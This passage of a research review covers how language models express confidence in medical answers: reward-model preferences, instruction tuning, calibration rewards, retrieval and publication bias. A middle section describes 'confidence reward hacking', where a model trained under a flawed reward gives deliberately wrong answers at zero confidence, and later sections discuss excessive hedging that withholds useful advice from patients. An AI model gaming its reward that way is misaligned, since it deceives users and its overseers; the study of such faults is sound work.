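Afterwards, the reward models gave higher scores to blunt answers on questions they could judge correctly and to hedged answers on questions they got wrong. The hedges in this test were about whether an answer was right. Raters might react differently to a hedge like "probably reduces", which describes the strength of the evidence.

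Scoring rules can have a similar effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. A penalty for wrong answers removes this incentive to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

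Further training seems to harm calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models on a general knowledge test before and after instruction tuning. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 with the usual chat format, although accuracy improved by about 5 points. Stated confidence also became less accurate, which agrees with the findings of Zhang's team but not with those of Terranova and colleagues. Instruction tuning usually combines several kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) suggests comparing models after each stage, which would isolate it.

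The chat format matters because models are more confident in answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on the measure. With GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. Their remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. This takes almost no extra work and reduces overconfidence, but it lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. A model that was equally sure of its answers for a 60-year-old and an 80-year-old could become less sure of both answers but still be equally sure of each.

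If raters prefer firm answers whoever the patient is, training pushes confidence towards the top of the scale for every patient group and makes it less likely to drop when the evidence is weak. This would explain high confidence across all groups better than it would explain differences between them.

Rewarding caution alone could also encourage vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models were miscalibrated on vague answers more than half the time. A vague statement such as "results vary between individuals" doesn't tell an older patient that the trials enrolled younger people.

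### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q, with the reward

R = Y − (q − Y)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

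Small changes to the reward can remove the incentive to answer correctly. Without the first Y, a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and receive no penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this when training on ordinary question sets, and they call it confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The table compares the expected reward for an honest answer with the reward for a deliberately wrong one. The third scheme replaces the squared error with the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

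| Reward | Honest answer, 80% likely to be right | Honest answer, 50% likely to be right | Deliberately wrong, zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | −0.16 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Correctness and squared error | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Correctness and logarithm | 0.30 | −0.19 | 0 |

Under the third scheme, a model scores higher by giving wrong answers on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. It would still answer easy questions honestly, so the fault might go unnoticed. Tan and colleagues prove which schemes are safe. A safe scheme must reward accurate confidence and, when confidence is close to zero, must score a right answer at least as high as a wrong one. Some safe schemes penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, which may suit medicine.

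Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, two-thirds of which lacked some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training for correctness. Accuracy was about the same (62% against 63%). On six other sets of questions, ECE was 0.21 against 0.46. That is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 points would still mislead a patient, and none of the six sets was medical. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after similar training, a model gave most of its remaining wrong answers a confidence of 50% or less. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) applies the idea to whole radiology reports and to single sentences.

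Like SuffiCE, all of these methods require labels showing which answers are right. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that such labels are usually unavailable for open-ended answers, and suggests using agreement among repeated answers instead. For an untested treatment, that would reward a model for repeating the same guess.

Later trials could supply some of the missing labels. A developer could collect treatments that were first tested in a patient group after a chosen date, such as statins in healthy people over 70 or antidepressants in people with dementia. The developer would give the model only the research from before that date and reward it according to the later result. Its confidence should then approach the rate at which such inferences are right. But researchers choose which treatments to test, so those that reach a trial may be more promising than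 those that never do.

### Retrieving phrases and retrieving studies

A model that lacks the relevant studies could search for them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that retrieves hedges instead of studies. It first estimates a model's confidence in an answer, for example from how well 20 repeated answers agree, and corrects that estimate using questions with known answers. It then looks up phrases that convey about that much confidence, and another model rewrites the answer with them.

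The rewriting worked on all three general question sets and with all three ways of estimating confidence. Across five open models, it reduced calibration error in the wording by 12% to 62% on average, even when the researchers fitted the correction on one set and tested it on another. Agreement between repeated answers was generally the best confidence estimate to start from. Three language models, rather than human readers, rated how confident each answer sounded, but the researchers checked these ratings against human ones.

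The method fixes wording that doesn't match a model's internal confidence, but it can't correct that confidence for missing research. If a model answers twenty times that a statin will help an 80-year-old with diabetes, the method will probably produce a confident phrase. It might be more useful if it started from an evidence grade, since GRADE already has a phrase for each level.

Searching for studies takes time and can bring in irrelevant text, so some systems search only when the model's confidence is low. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule with Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions from each of three medical sets. The model first answered from memory. If the probabilities of its top two options were close, it received five retrieved documents and answered again.

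| Question set | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval every time | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on the two easier question sets, where retrieval made little difference. It was useless for this on the specialist questions, where retrieval helped most. Stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers and five statistical corrections did no better. On 200 of the specialist questions, the best confidence-based rule got 19% right, compared with 27% for retrieving every time.

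Some of this failure was unavoidable. The specialist questions have ten options, so random guessing gets 10% right. If the model could answer some questions and guessed at random on the rest, it could answer only about 5% of the questions, and nearly two-thirds of its right answers were lucky guesses. No confidence score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the highest possible AUROC would have been about 0.68, still well above the observed 0.51. Luck also matters much less for Qwen3.7-Plus, one of five larger models in a follow-up test. It got 57.5% of the specialist questions right, yet the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.87 on the licensing exam to 0.61 on these questions. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, stated confidence was close to useless even on the licensing exam.

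She and colleagues recommend retrieving documents by default when nobody has checked a model's confidence on that kind of question. This is sensible for under-studied patients, because a model that is wrongly sure about a pregnant patient would never start a search. But the documents in their test came from the licensing exam's training questions, so the result supports searching every time without measuring how much the research literature would help.

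A system that always searches also needs a way to detect when it has found nothing relevant. Jiang, Fu and colleagues tested two signals for this with 300 scientific claims and a collection of 5,183 abstracts: how well the best abstract matched the claim, and how much better it matched than the second-best. This gap was the better guide to whether the top abstract was relevant. But when the researchers hid relevant abstracts, the gap was the worst of three guides to whether the collection contained any. A search about statins and diabetes in 80-year-olds will always return something, and a system that relies on the gap could treat a trial in 60-year-olds as an answer.

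Retrieval therefore solves only part of the problem. Search may have worked on the climate statements by finding the published grade, but no such grade exists for most patient groups. Even when models had the right trials, they often read an inconclusive result as "no difference".

### Is the literature itself overconfident?

Even a model that reproduced the published literature perfectly could be too confident, because the literature can overstate how often trials succeed. The FDA judged about half of the registered antidepressant trials positive, but in the journals, 48 of 51 (94%) appeared positive.

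The idea that selective publication makes models overclaim is a hypothesis. The closest support is *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, which argues from word frequencies that biases in training text distort models' stated confidence. Its argument is about how people write in general, not about which studies get published.

Two results suggest that the literature is at most part of the cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that base models trained on large amounts of text were fairly well calibrated until instruction tuning, although they tested the models on exam questions, where publication bias has little effect. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models' summaries contained broad conclusions more often than the abstracts did, so the models added overstatement.

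Researchers could test the hypothesis with drugs whose unpublished failed trials are known from regulators' files. They would pair each drug with another that has an equally positive published record but no unpublished failed trials. If a model was trained only on journal articles, its confidence in the two drugs should be about equal, though the evidence for the drug with unpublished failures is weaker. Researchers could also train two copies of a small model, one on the original abstracts and one on abstracts with corrected conclusions.

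The obvious remedy is to have models search trial registries and regulators' reviews as well as journals. This would help most for patient groups with few trials. If researchers have run two trials in pregnant women and published only the favourable one, the journals contain half of the evidence.

### Could hedging harm under-studied patients?

If these remedies worked, models would become less confident about people whom trials have neglected, and those patients would receive more hedged advice than everyone else. For example, a 60-year-old would be told that a statin works, while an 80-year-old with diabetes would be told that the evidence is limited and to ask a doctor, who has the same limited evidence. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* warns that underconfidence may make a model less useful in the clinic and reduce users' trust.

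Hedging about a treatment that works could do substantial harm. In STAREE, atorvastatin prevented about 23 major cardiovascular events per 1,000 people. If a hedged answer led 200 of every 1,000 such people to refuse the drug, about five more of them would have an event over six years. The 200 figure is invented, but Schneider and colleagues found that a "low quality" label made people less willing to wear eye protection. Hedging does much less harm when the treatment turns out not to work. For example, stroke patients who turned down compression stockings would have lost almost nothing.

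An answer can admit a gap in the evidence and still give firm advice. Doctors have to make a choice for every patient, and the better option may be clear even when the size of its benefit isn't. The World Health Organization panel strongly recommended against certain COVID-19 antibodies on the basis of laboratory tests, without new trials. A useful answer about a patient from an under-studied group would state the gap, give the best indirect evidence and recommend an action.

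For the 80-year-old with diabetes, it might read: "Trials have included few people your age with diabetes. In healthier people over 70, a statin prevented about 23 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 1,000 people over six years. In younger adults, the benefit was about the same with or without diabetes. Starting a statin is reasonable, unless side effects or other illnesses matter more to you." This wording ties the uncertainty to one specific claim and gives the patient the reason for it.

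Sometimes the strongest evidence is for a treatment the patient didn't ask about. A pregnant smoker who asks about varenicline should hear that no studies have tested it in pregnancy, that a few trials suggest nicotine replacement may help, and that strong evidence supports counselling. An answer that only hedged about varenicline would leave out counselling, the option most likely to help her.

It is not yet known whether patients would respond to such answers as intended. Schneider and colleagues tested a short label on a graphic, without indirect evidence or a recommendation. A trial could randomly assign people to a confident answer, a hedged one, or one that states the gap in the evidence and recommends an action, then measure what they understood and what they chose.

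The reply is weakest where indirect evidence is a poor guide, as with the dose of lamotrigine in pregnancy. A model shouldn't recommend the usual dose just to sound helpful. It can still recommend checking the drug's level in the woman's blood and adjusting the dose as the pregnancy progresses.
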